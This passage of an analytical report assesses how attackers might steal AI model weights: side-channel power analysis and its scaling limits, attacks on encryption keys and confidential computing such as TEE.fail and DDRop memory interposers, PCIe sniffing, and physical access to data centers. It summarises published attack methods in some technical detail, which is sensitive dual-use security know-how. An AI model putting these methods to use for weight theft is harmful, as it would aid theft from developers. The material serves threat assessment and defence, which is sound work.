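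If a weight's input is nearly the same every time, CPA has little to compare. An image classifier gradually discards detail until only the category is left, so the values in its deeper layers vary less than the original pixels.

The choice of inputs affects how quickly this happens. Random pixels, which earlier attacks used, produced too little variety in the deeper layers, so the attack made far more errors with them than with real photographs. The attack did worse still on networks with random weights, getting every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth layer onward, because the values either grew too large for the 16-bit format or shrank towards zero.

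Qaiss and colleagues also found a partial remedy. A convolutional layer applies the same weight at many positions in an image, and some positions receive more varied data than others. The researchers picked the best position for each weight instead of always using the same one. With 40,000 traces, the attack on VGG-11 succeeded only with this change.

Even so, the number of traces needed rose with each layer of VGG-11, from 500 for the second to 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. Qaiss and colleagues describe the growth as exponential. If the number had kept doubling, the eleventh layer would have needed more than 300,000 traces, but 20,000 were enough to produce a working copy of the whole network. Depth clearly makes the attack harder, but we can't tell from three networks how quickly the difficulty would grow in a much deeper one.

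They conclude that their techniques are unlikely to scale to large language models, noting that GPT-3 has 96 layers and PaLM, an older Google model, has 118, compared with 21 in ResNet-18. That is a reasonable expectation, but they did not simulate a language model. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, while their networks chose among only ten categories, so its data may stay more varied in the deeper layers.

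### Adding realistic noise

A small amount of noise greatly increased the number of traces the attack needed. When Qaiss and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 4 bits to each measurement, making a functional copy of the eight-layer network took about 200,000 traces instead of 5,000. At 8 bits it took 400,000, and at 16 bits even 800,000 were too few.

Real measurements are much noisier than that. To estimate how much, Qaiss and colleagues simulated the BarraCUDA experiment with random weights, random inputs and 12.24 million traces. As in the original experiment, they gave the attacker the correct values of all earlier weights. They then adjusted the noise until the success rate was consistent with BarraCUDA's. At the resulting standard deviation of 850 bits, the attack recovered 85.76 percent of the weights tested in the first layer and 76.39 percent in the second.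 A 16-bit total can change by at most 16 bits, so the noise was more than 50 times the largest possible signal.

Next they made the test more realistic by using a trained EfficientNet-B0 and suitable images, and by letting the attacker's mistakes in one layer affect the next. With the same noise and number of traces, the attack recovered 33.9 percent of the first-layer weights and 1.74 percent of the second-layer weights. A weight counts as wrong here even if it is only slightly off. But with so few correct weights in the second layer, the attacker has little accurate information for recovering the third.

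This noise level comes from one measurement setup on one small board. Repeating the test with Kraken's warp-level model might give better results. A data-center GPU runs many more calculations at once, which would probably make the noise worse.

### What grows with the size of the model

One weight can require 300,000 traces, but an attacker can reuse the same traces for every weight. A trillion weights therefore don't require a trillion times as many traces, which would be 3 × 10¹⁷. In principle, a model with ten times as many weights in each layer doesn't need ten times as many traces.

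There are exceptions. Kimi K3 uses only 16 of the 896 experts in a layer for each token. If it uses them all equally often, an attacker needs about 56 times as many tokens to observe a particular expert as they would if every token used it. Attacks that need specially chosen inputs may also need separate recordings for different weights, because an input that isolates one weight won't isolate the others.

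The number of places to measure also grows with model size. A GPU contains many separate processing blocks, called streaming multiprocessors. On the small board used for Kraken, every active block leaked some weights, but a single block did not necessarily leak all of them. Horvath and colleagues expect larger models to require probes at more blocks. A near-field attacker would also have to probe every accelerator that holds part of the model, at the same time or one after another. There are at least 64 such accelerators in the setup Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3.

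Each recording also gets longer, since it has to cover every layer. Suppose a large model takes 10 milliseconds to produce a token. At Kraken's near-field rate of 20 billion samples a second, one trace would contain 200 million samples. At one byte per sample, 300,000 traces would fill 60 terabytes for each probe position. A well-funded attacker could store that much data, but would also have to get it out of the building.

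### The computation for a trillion weights

After collecting the traces, the attacker has to test guesses against them, and this work does grow with the number of weights. Kraken's far-field test on Llama used 4,000 averaged traces. If comparing one guess with one averaged trace is one step, an attack using that many traces would take roughly the number of guesses per weight, times 4,000, times the number of weights.

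The result depends almost entirely on what the attacker already knows. Each result on that GPU combines eight weights. If the attacker knows seven of them, as the test assumed, there are 5,106 candidates for the eighth. For a trillion weights:

5,106 × 4,000 × 10¹² ≈ 2 × 10¹⁹ steps

If the attacker has to guess the combined contribution of the other seven as well, the search grows to about 44 bits per weight:

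2⁴⁴ × 4,000 × 10¹² ≈ 7 × 10²⁸ steps

The second total is more than 3 billion times the first. An attacker who works through each group of eight in order still faces the larger search, because most of the group remains unknown for most of the process. To need only the smaller search, they would have to learn the other seven weights some other way or observe the sums inside the Tensor Core. Horvath and colleagues could not determine exactly how the chip calculates those sums.

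The steps in this estimate can be roughly compared with the operations used to train large models, though the two aren't exactly the same. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports a newer New York Times estimate of nearly 10²⁷ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10²⁶. A commenter replied that the company's largest models may have used more.

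The larger search would therefore take about 70 times as many operations as training GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, so training runs could reach that size in under three years. But anyone with that much computing power could train their own model. The smaller search would take about one 50-millionth of GPT-6 Astra's training compute.

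Real attack software is slower than these comparisons suggest. Qaiss and colleagues spent about 2,400 GPU-hours, worth more than $5,000, on their attempt to extract ResNet-18 with 200,000 traces. Testing roughly 35,000 guesses for each of 11 million weights against every trace in that time works out to about 9 billion steps a second on each GPU. At the same speed and price, the smaller search would take around 640,000 GPU-hours and cost about $1.4 million, which a state or a large company could easily afford. The larger search would take about 2 × 10¹⁵ GPU-hours, or 250 billion years on a single GPU.

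Both estimates favor the attacker. They assume that 4,000 averaged traces are enough, although in the experiment that many identified only one weight out of three. The larger search also assumes that the attacker can hold the other seven weights' contribution constant.

### Ways to make the problem smaller

#### Stealing only an adapter

A thief who wants only a LoRA adapter for an open model has far fewer weights to recover. Horvath and colleagues consider a 44-bit search practical in that case for an attacker with enough computing power.

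An adapter with 10 million weights would reduce the larger search to 7 × 10²³ steps, less than a thousandth of GPT-6 Astra's training compute. Qaiss and colleagues' software would still take about 20 billion GPU-hours to run that search, so the attacker would need far more efficient software. If the attacker knew what the other weights contributed, the search would take about six hours on one GPU.

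Kraken detected the influence of individual weights in Llama, which gives the argument some support for language models. But the argument does not apply to a frontier developer that keeps its base model secret, since the thief would then need all the weights, as Horvath and colleagues acknowledge. Adapters also face simpler attacks that need no physical access. *StolenLoRA* (2025) describes how to copy an adapted image model's behavior by sending it synthetic pictures and training another model on its answers.

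#### Weights with fewer bits

Quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits, also reduces the number of guesses an attacker has to make. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, so a group of eight has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations. That is few enough that an attacker could guess the whole group at once without holding anything constant. Doing this for a trillion weights would take about 2 × 10²⁴ steps, roughly 30,000 times fewer than the 44-bit search. The possible values are also further apart, so rounding is less likely to hide the difference between them.

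This objection to the larger estimate is serious because Kimi K3 already comes mostly in a 4-bit format. But how much this format reduces the attacker's work depends on the hardware. If the chip adds up 16 weights before it writes a result, the attacker faces 2⁶⁴ combinations per group, and the total rises to about 5 × 10³³ steps. The attacker would also have to recover the scaling factors that convert the 4-bit values back into ordinary numbers.

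Horvath and colleagues point out another small leak. Software commonly scales each block of weights by the largest weight in it, so an attacker who knows the block size knows that every block contains a weight at the edge of the range, though not which one it is.

The physical evidence on attacks against quantized weights comes from image classifiers with 8-bit weights. Horvath and colleagues tested Llama with 16-bit weights. Qaiss and colleagues acknowledge that models with whole-number weights may be easier to attack than the ones they simulated, and leave the question to future work.

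#### Recovering some layers and retraining the rest

The early layers are the easiest to extract, so an attacker could keep those and train new versions of the others. The attacker can tell where the extraction starts to fail, because the best guess for a weight no longer stands out from the other guesses. On all three of their networks, Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers before that point, reset the others to random values, and trained the network on up to 50,000 labelled images.

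Recovering more layers reduced the number of images needed to bring a copy within 1.1 percentage points of the original network's accuracy. The partial copies also made it easier to create images that fool the original, so they may be useful even to an attacker who doesn't want to run the model.

These results are weak evidence about language models. The labelled images came from CIFAR-10, a small public dataset that suits the task exactly, whereas the training data for a frontier model are largely secret. A thief who recovered the first five layers of a 96-layer model would still have to train the other 91, which is most of the expense the thief was trying to avoid.

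#### Getting more from each trace

Kraken needed far fewer traces than the first version of BarraCUDA, but the experiments are too different to show how much of the gain comes from better methods. Better equipment can also reduce noise, but the simulated attack failed at 21 layers even without noise. Qaiss and colleagues therefore expect full extraction to require new techniques.

Their simulated attack could be improved, because it used only one position per trace for each weight, whereas Kraken combined several. A language model multiplies most of its weights by every token in the prompt, so a thousand-token prompt could provide up to a thousand observations of the same weight in one trace. That might greatly reduce the number of runs an attacker has to record. Neither team has tested this on the deeper layers of a language model.

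#### Leaving the analysis to AI

AI could take over much of the skilled work in these attacks, such as reading machine code, aligning traces and choosing where to put the probe. In *Autonomous LLM-Orchestrated Side-Channel Extraction Against Fully Unrolled and Masked Architectures*, Gurram, Idowu and colleagues (2026) let a language model direct side-channel attacks on encryption hardware whose parallel design produces a lot of noise. Their targets were ciphers, so this is not direct evidence about model weights.

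Automation would reduce the work of planning and adapting an attack, and might also produce much faster software. It would not by itself change the number of guesses or add variety to the data in deep layers. An AI system that invented a better attack could change both, and estimates based on today's methods can't rule that out.

### Combining side channels with mathematics

CPA tries to read the value of each weight from the signal. In *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024, final version 2026), Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues use the signal only to find out whether a neuron is on or off, and calculate the weights from those results.

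The method relies on ReLU, which switches a neuron on when its weighted sum rises above zero. For each neuron, the attack runs as follows:

1. Find one input that switches the neuron on and another that leaves it off.
2. Try the input halfway between them, and use the electromagnetic signal to see which state the neuron is in.
3. Keep halving the distance until the two inputs almost meet. At that point the weighted sum is almost exactly zero.
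4. Collect enough of these points and solve the resulting equations for the weights.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs and switches on at the point where they are 1 and 2. Then *w*₁ · 1 + *w*₂ · 2 = 0, so the second weight is minus half the first. The equations give only the ratios between each neuron's weights, but this is enough for a functional copy because the next layer's weights can compensate for the unknown scale. The attacker then determines the signs, calculates the layer's outputs and moves on to the next layer.

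On a microcontroller, a single trace identified a neuron's state correctly 85.9 percent of the time, and a majority vote over seven traces raised this above 99 percent. The largest network that Coqueret and colleagues extracted had 1.7 million parameters, and the copy matched the original's answer on 93.2 percent of test images. The extraction took 2²⁶ (about 67 million) queries. This count assumes that every reading is correct, so a real attack would need several times as many traces.

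Errors built up with depth here too. In a network of 935,370 parameters, the largest error in a weight grew about 3,000-fold between the first layer and the fourth, but stayed tiny. When Coqueret and colleagues gave the attack perfect copies of the earlier layers, the error stopped growing with depth.

The method is hard to transfer to a language model. It needs inputs that the attacker can adjust in ever smaller steps, but there is no text halfway between two tokens. It also needs to measure one neuron at a time, which is much easier on a microcontroller than on a GPU running thousands of calculations at once. Many language models also use smooth activation functions, which lack the sharp switch between on and off that the method relies on.

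Smooth functions can still leak in other ways. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes an attack on a network inside an SGX enclave, an area of memory that Intel processors isolate from other software. Without using a probe, the attacker watched which memory pages the program used while calculating an exponential function. The attack targeted 1,200 parameters of a small network running on an ordinary processor.

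## Could an attacker read the memory or steal the encryption key instead?

Recovering weights one at a time gets harder as models grow. Stealing the key to an encrypted copy of the weights avoids that problem, because an AES key has 128 to 256 bits no matter how large the file is.

Power analysis is also far better suited to stealing keys than weights. In the noise-free simulation, fewer than ten traces were enough to recover an AES key. A thief can quickly check a candidate key by decrypting a little of the file and seeing whether the result looks like weights, but there is no similarly quick check for a single weight. If the measurements leave 30 bits of the key uncertain, a computer has to try only about a billion keys.

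A larger file gives the attacker more to observe. AES works on 16 bytes at a time, so decrypting Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take nearly 100 billion AES operations. If the operator used one key for the whole file, the attacker could try to measure that key during each operation. But server processors run AES in fast dedicated circuits, which makes the signal harder to measure, and an operator can encrypt parts of the file with many different keys.

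### From the encrypted file to the accelerator

An operator who encrypts the weights has to decide which machines may receive the key. One solution is a key broker, a server that releases the key only to machines that pass a check. The check relies on attestation, a signed statement from a chip proving which hardware and software are running. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes such a scheme from OPAQUE, a confidential computing company. With a GPU that supports confidential computing, the weights would reach the accelerator roughly as follows:

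1. The server fetches the encrypted file from storage.
2. It starts the software that will run the model in a protected part of memory. The software asks the broker for a challenge, a value that works only once.
3. The processor, and the GPU if the broker requires it, sign reports tied to that challenge and to a fingerprint of the software.
4. The broker checks the signatures and confirms that the certificates behind them are still valid. If everything matches, it sends the key in a form that only this software can open.
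5. The software decrypts the weights in the processor's protected memory and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted link.
6. The GPU decrypts the traffic and stores the weights in HBM.

Several secrets protect the weights along the way, and each would give a thief something different.

| Stolen secret | What it opens | What the thief still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Key to the weights file | Every copy encrypted with that key | The encrypted file |
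| Processor's attestation key | False reports, which may persuade the broker to release the file's key | Access to the broker, and the encrypted file |
| Key for the link to the GPU | The traffic on that link during one session | A recording of the link while the weights were loading |
| Key that encrypts the processor's memory | Whatever that memory holds | A copy of the encrypted memory while the weights were in it |

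None of these secrets contains the weights, so the thief also needs an encrypted copy, taken from storage or captured on the server.

The attestation key is the most versatile of these secrets because the broker cannot tell when it has been stolen. Pogorelec points out that a signature made with a stolen key is as valid as one made by the chip.

### What confidential computing covers

The main forms of confidential computing on the processor are Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Both protect a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares a physical server with others. They encrypt its memory and keep out the hypervisor, the program that manages the virtual machines. Intel's older SGX does the same for a smaller area of memory called an enclave.

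Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing, and the feature shipped in July 2023. According to Intel's documentation, a GPU alone is not a complete trusted environment, so a protected virtual machine on the CPU has to verify it. The virtual machine and the GPU then exchange keys and encrypt everything they send each other.

Large models also send data between GPUs. Nvidia's Blackwell generation encrypts those links for groups of up to eight GPUs, far fewer than the 64 accelerators Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3. Nvidia reports that inference with this encryption runs at up to 98 percent of its normal speed. According to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends the protection to a whole rack.

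According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, the H100 uses access controls to keep other software out of the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but does not encrypt the contents. Anyone who tapped the connections to that memory could read the weights. Those connections are inside the sealed package, though, so reaching them would be much harder than fitting a circuit board into a memory socket.

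Support also varies by manufacturer. Around the start of 2026, elsiejang1 found that only Nvidia offered confidential computing on the accelerator itself. AMD's Instinct GPUs could connect securely to a protected virtual machine but had no protected environment. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips had no equivalent, although both companies offered other protections for the servers around them. Anthropic, for example, runs its models on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, so a thief needs to attack only the least protected copy.

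Even where these features exist, they mainly defend against hostile software. AMD and Intel exclude attacks with an interposer from their guarantees. RAND noted in 2024, citing Nvidia's documentation, that the H100's protection did not cover physical attacks either.

### Interposers on server memory

In 2025 and 2026, researchers published four attacks on server processors. Each attack used an interposer to record the encrypted memory traffic or interfere with it. All four required physical access to fit the interposer, and those on current DDR5 memory also required control of the server's software.

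#### Battering RAM and WireTap

The first two attacks, both from 2025, worked on DDR4, the previous generation of server memory. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM, a device that cost under 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. It redirects the processor's memory requests so that two different addresses lead to the same location. According to Intel (2025), the attacker could then read and change data inside SGX enclaves.

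Battering RAM reads encrypted memory without breaking the encryption. Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test equipment, explains that the researchers copied encrypted data from a victim's enclave into one of their own, where the processor decrypted it. On AMD's SEV-SNP, they recorded the encrypted fingerprint of a legitimate virtual machine and replayed it as a malicious one started. The processor then certified the malicious machine as genuine.

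The WireTap attack, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, is passive and used equipment that cost about $1,000. Intel describes how the attacker builds a dictionary that matches encrypted values to the original values. Intel also acknowledges that both attacks can expose SGX attestation keys.

#### TEE.fail

In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, from the same team as WireTap, extended that attack to DDR5. It used a listening device built from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attack also required modifying the server's operating system. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that the attack takes three minutes.

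The weakness is that the processor encrypts memory deterministically. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bits, so an observer who cannot decrypt a value can still tell when it reappears.

The attack exploits these repetitions while the processor signs an attestation report. To sign, the software picks a secret random number, *k*, and uses it a few bits at a time to choose entries from a small table. The attacker works out what each entry looks like when encrypted and watches which ones the software reads. If the table has 16 entries, each read reveals four bits of *k*, and 64 reads reveal all 256 bits.

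With *k*, the attacker can calculate the permanent signing key, *d*, from the standard formula for this type of signature:

d = (s · k − z) / r (mod n)

The signature consists of *r* and *s*, *z* is a fingerprint of the signed message, and *n* is a public constant. "Mod *n*" means taking the remainder after division by *n*. The attacker has everything on the right except *k*, so *TEE.fail* needed only one signature to extract an attestation key. By contrast, BarraCUDA averaged about 300,000 traces for each 8-bit weight.

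The dictionary method is much less useful against the weights themselves because it relies on a table with only a few entries. A 16-byte block of memory holds eight 16-bit weights or 32 4-bit weights and has 2¹²⁸ possible values, too many to list. The researchers' equipment also observed only one memory channel at a time, on servers with at least 16 channels.

Encrypted memory can still leak information about a model. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights from patterns in encrypted data. But the model's size is again an obstacle when an attacker infers weights from patterns, unlike when the attacker steals a key.

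The researchers stole attestation keys from Intel machines that had every security update. An attacker with a stolen key can sign false reports about any processor, including one with no protection switched on.

The researchers also got around GPU attestation, although they did not extract a key from a GPU. They presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as if it described their own, and combined it with a false report from the processor. This let them run a language-model service with no protection while passing Nvidia's check. A key broker that accepted the same evidence could release the key that decrypts a model's weights.

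The researchers also attacked Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps the same master key in an enclave on every computer that validates its transactions. They extracted a private key from one such computer and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network. A developer that encrypted every copy of a model with the same key would run a similar risk, since an attacker would need to compromise only one of its servers.

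The attack is most dangerous to services that anyone can join, because their operators may not know where a computer is or who has handled it. A frontier developer can keep a list of its own processors and refuse all others. A key stolen from a second-hand server would then be useless, so the thief would have to attack a machine on the list. *TEE.fail* recommends such lists, and several blockchain projects have started to adopt them.

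#### DDRop

The newest of these attacks gives the most direct access to data. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used $159 worth of parts to build a device that blocks selected writes to memory. The processor then reads the old data as if it were current. Server memory encryption cannot detect this, because the old data still decrypts correctly.

The device works at full DDR5 speed, whereas TEE.fail had to slow the memory down, which an operator might notice. An attacker needs a few minutes of physical access to the server to install it and can do the rest through software. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, and that earlier attacks could only read data.

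On TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues used missing writes to access other virtual machines' memory. They could then switch a victim's machine into debug mode, with a 50 percent chance of success on each attempt. Debug mode let them copy the machine's memory unencrypted. Afterwards they restored the original data, and the machine kept running with its attestation intact.

The published demonstrations did not involve model weights. But a virtual machine that prepares a model for a GPU has to decrypt the weights, so its memory contains the key and, at least briefly, the weights. An attacker who could read that memory would get exact values without having to test guesses or average out noise.

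This part of the attack works only in TDX's default mode. An optional mode with stronger integrity checks prevents the attacker from tampering with another customer's virtual machine. But in either mode, the attacker can start a malicious virtual machine and give it the fingerprint of a trusted one. A broker that relied on that fingerprint would send the key to the attacker's software.

| Attack | Memory | Cost of the equipment | Method | What the researchers obtained |
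|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under €50 | Redirects requests | Access to SGX enclaves; false attestation on SEV-SNP |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Records traffic | SGX attestation keys |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records traffic | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Discards writes | Unencrypted memory and false attestation on TDX |

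These prices are a poor guide to the difficulty of a real theft. They leave out the researchers' time, and the DDRop figure also excludes assembly. But the DDRop team has released its designs and code, so later attackers will not have to repeat all of that work. For a well-funded group, the hard part would be getting the device into the right server.

#### How the chipmakers responded

Intel and AMD did not dispute the results, but neither treated them as flaws to fix. Intel said in its announcement on *TEE.fail* that it still considers such physical attacks out of scope. It also declined to assign WireTap and Battering RAM a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations for TEE.fail.

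Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reports that Nvidia acknowledged the problem and was preparing a statement.

Existing processors are unlikely to get a complete fix. Intel told the *TEE.fail* researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption with an update. The company moved to deterministic encryption to protect up to a terabyte of memory, compared with 512 megabytes in the older version of SGX. Intel recommends the stronger integrity mode against attacks like Battering RAM, but DDRop can forge attestation even with that mode on.

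The chipmakers say customers must trust whoever physically controls the server. That is reasonable for a developer with its own guarded data center, but less reassuring for one that rents servers, since confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from their cloud provider.

### Stealing keys through software alone

Some recent attacks reach the same secrets without an interposer. *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor can interfere while an AMD processor sets up its protections at startup. The hypervisor can then read and change the memory of protected virtual machines or produce valid attestation reports for them.

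*StackWarp*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, describes another attack on SEV-SNP. The attack recovered a private RSA key from a protected virtual machine and worked even on fully updated AMD Zen 5 processors. The attacker's program has to run on the same processor core as the victim's, which requires the operator to let two programs share a core.

Both attacks assume that the attacker already controls the host's software, as TEE.fail and DDRop do. An attacker with that control has much less reason to visit the server in person, at least until AMD or the operator fixes the vulnerabilities. Interposer attacks are harder to fix, because a software update can't repair deterministic encryption or make old data detectable.

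### Reading the weights directly

If the weights cross a connection unencrypted, an attacker can copy them without a key. In *Hermes Attack* (2021), Zhu, Cheng and colleagues recorded the traffic on PCIe, the connection between a computer's processor and its GPU. They used it to reconstruct entire neural networks that were as accurate as the originals. Because the weights were unencrypted, much of the work was decoding Nvidia's undocumented data format.

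Scale is a much smaller problem for this method than for power analysis. A current PCIe connection can carry around 64 gigabytes a second, so the 205 gigabytes that each of AMD's eight GPUs held for Kimi K3 would cross it in a little over three seconds. The attacker would need to record all eight connections, but only once.

Hermes targeted consumer graphics cards, and the traffic it recorded was unencrypted. Confidential computing on Nvidia's data-center GPUs now encrypts this kind of traffic, so the same recording would yield only scrambled data. But operators have to switch this protection on, and many accelerators from other companies have no equivalent.

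Some GPUs have also exposed data that a previous program left behind. In 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. These chips did not clear a small, fast working memory between programs, so one user's program could read what another's had left there. On a desktop graphics card, Trail of Bits used the flaw to reconstruct a chatbot's answers to another user. Nvidia's GPUs were not affected, and several of the affected manufacturers released fixes.

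That working memory holds only small pieces of a calculation at a time. An attacker might collect fragments of weights from it, but would have to work out where each belonged. The attacker's program would also have to share a GPU with the model, which isn't possible on reserved machines.

### Which limits disappear and which remain

Stealing a key avoids the limits that make power analysis so unpromising for large models. The number of layers, the rounding of running totals and the lack of variety in deep layers don't make the key harder to steal. A thief with the right key and the encrypted file also gets an exact copy of the model, whether it has a million weights or several trillion.

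A thief with the key would still need the encrypted weights. For a model like Kimi K3, that means copying more than a terabyte from the developer's storage and getting it out without being stopped. Changing the key afterwards would not protect the stolen copy, because the old key would still open it.

The demonstrated DDR5 attacks also require an unusual combination of access, because the attacker must both control the server's software and install a device in the server. Without confidential computing, an attacker who controls the software may be able to copy the weights directly from memory without installing the device. These attacks are therefore most relevant to developers who already use confidential computing to protect their models from their own administrators and cloud providers.

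For those developers, an interposer is a more plausible threat than a probe that measures the weights one by one. The equipment is cheap, and researchers have shown that the method works on current server processors. Whether it could be used to steal a frontier model depends mainly on who can open the server, what else they control, and whether they can also obtain the encrypted weights.

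## Could an attacker get close enough to the hardware, and what would it cost to block the signal?

Every published extraction of weights from a GPU was done on a machine the researchers controlled. They could open it, choose its inputs and record it for days. A thief in a data center would lose most of these advantages, but researchers have measured the effects of only a few.

### How a data center differs from a laboratory

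| | In the experiments | In a data center | Measured or assumed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling | No heatsink when using a near-field probe | Heatsink or liquid-cooled plate pressed against the chip | Assumed, although a weak signal did escape from an unmodified desktop card |
| Casing | Bare board, or a desktop computer with a glass panel | Metal servers in metal racks | Measured only for a signal from ordinary computer memory |
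| Other machines | One GPU | Thousands of GPUs running together | Assumed |
| Inputs | Known, and often chosen or repeated | Requests from many customers in one batch | Partly measured, with batches of 16 on a small board |
| Recording time | One to ten days for BarraCUDA | Until someone notices | Recording time measured, risk of discovery assumed |

An attacker can easily remove the heatsink from a Jetson board because the board draws only about 10 watts and a fan can keep it cool, whereas AMD's MI355X data-center GPU can draw 1,400 watts. Horvath and colleagues warn that removing the heatsink could damage even a desktop card, and that an overheating GPU might shut down and ruin the attack. The attacker might not have to uncover the chip, since BarraCUDA also worked with a probe at nearby capacitors. Horvath and colleagues did not test a data-center GPU, though they discussed them.

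Metal casing weakens radio signals, but the best available measurement is of a deliberate transmission rather than an accidental leak. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) cites the BitJabber experiment, in which software made a computer's memory transmit data by radio. The signal carried more than 8 metres from a computer with a glass side, but only about 3 metres from one in a standard metal case.

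An antenna in a data hall would also pick up signals from many GPUs of the same type running at similar frequencies. Nearby GPUs that hold the same weights would not strengthen the signal, because they process different inputs at different times. A directional antenna could reduce the interference, but nobody has published a measurement of how much would remain.

CPA requires known inputs. A customer knows their own prompts, but the server processes them together with other people's. BarraCUDA tested a mild version of this problem by increasing the batch from one input to 16 on the Jetson Orin Nano. The attack then needed 500,000 traces instead of about 300,000, and collecting and aligning them took five days instead of two. The result may not apply to larger GPUs, which can work on more of the batch at the same time, and a thief would not know the other customers' inputs.

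The service also decides which server handles each prompt. If a developer spread requests evenly over 1,000 copies of a model, a thief recording one copy would have to send two billion prompts to collect two million traces, the number used in the one-metre antenna test. Someone who could read the server's logs would avoid this problem, but might also have easier ways to reach the weights.

The equipment would have to stay in place while the attacker collects the signal. An oscilloscope connected to an open server would be hard to explain for ten minutes, let alone ten days. An antenna and a small radio are easier to hide, but they receive a much weaker signal.

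### Who could still get near

Guards and cameras keep strangers out of a data center, but some people have to handle the machines. Many developers rent servers from a cloud provider or space in another company's building (colocation), so some of these people don't work for the developer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) lists both states and sophisticated insiders among the threats to frontier data centers.

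A technician may have a few minutes alone with an open server and a good reason to be there. That could be enough time to fit an interposer, but not to record millions of traces. To record that many, the technician would have to leave a probe inside, keep the server cool and running, and come back for the data.

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, that would make even a short visit difficult. They would require two authorised people to be present at all times in the areas where the weights are, and a constant escort for anyone without the top clearance. The rules are a goal for 2028 or 2029, and the draft does not claim that developers already follow them.

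#### Suppliers

A supplier can plant a device before the server arrives, which avoids the guards. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that attackers could tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before installation, and describes parts made in China as especially risky. Such devices can be small and cheap. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), Nevo, who led RAND's work on protecting weights, described a $180 USB cable with a hidden wireless device that lets an attacker control a computer remotely. Nevo had not seen any reports of its use.

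A planted probe would give an attacker access to the hardware, but it would still have to store the traces, estimated earlier at 60 terabytes per probe position, or send them out unnoticed. A supplier who could plant a probe would gain more from planting a device that copies data from a memory bus or an unencrypted cable.

#### Host states

A government could get close to the hardware in a data center within its borders by recruiting the guards, taking over the building next door, or ordering the landlord or power company to let its agents in. IAPS expects companies to build many AI data centers outside the West, partly because energy and permits are easier to get there, and considers those sites especially vulnerable.

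A host state would have less need to hide from local staff, but it would still have to keep the developer from noticing. A developer that saw servers go offline or temperatures rise could stop sending work to the site and withhold further decryption keys. Measuring the building's power supply from outside would be harder to notice, but it would show only the combined draw of thousands of GPUs.

IAPS also points out that independent researchers find AI hardware hard to study because manufacturers keep the designs secret. The lack of published attacks on data-center GPUs is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a widely tested chip. A state with the designs might know about leaks academic researchers have not found.

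### Models on a customer's premises

Some customers want a frontier model in their own building, usually because they can't send sensitive data to a public cloud. In 2025, Google began offering its Gemini models on Google Distributed Cloud, which customers can install in their own data centers, including those with no internet connection. The same year, OpenAI arranged to run one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

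In these cases the developer has to trust the customer's guards and technicians. That may be reasonable for a nuclear weapons laboratory, whose security is probably better than the developer's own. An ordinary company might have weaker security. A dishonest customer could choose the inputs, control the timing and leave equipment in place for weeks. Google's version for Nvidia Blackwell GPUs uses confidential computing to keep the customer's administrators away from the weights, but confidential computing gives only limited protection against physical attacks.

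RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites for running models in national security and emergency response. These sites would restrict physical access, run fixed software, and use data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. RAND argues that developers could build the sites with existing technology, but acknowledges that the restrictions make them unsuitable for general use.

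Models that companies put on phones and other devices are much more exposed, because the owner can open the device. But these models are small, because a phone has far too little memory for one the size of Kimi K3.

### Spying from another program on the machine

An attacker who rents part of a machine can take measurements without entering the building. Researchers have done this by reading the GPU's power sensors, temperature sensors and performance counters, and by timing delays in their own programs.

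#### Power sensors

In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) read an Nvidia A40's power and temperature about seven times a second for two minutes while it ran transformers, the type of network used in language models. From these readings, they could identify the number of layers and usually the model family. They needed only an ordinary user account to read the sensors.

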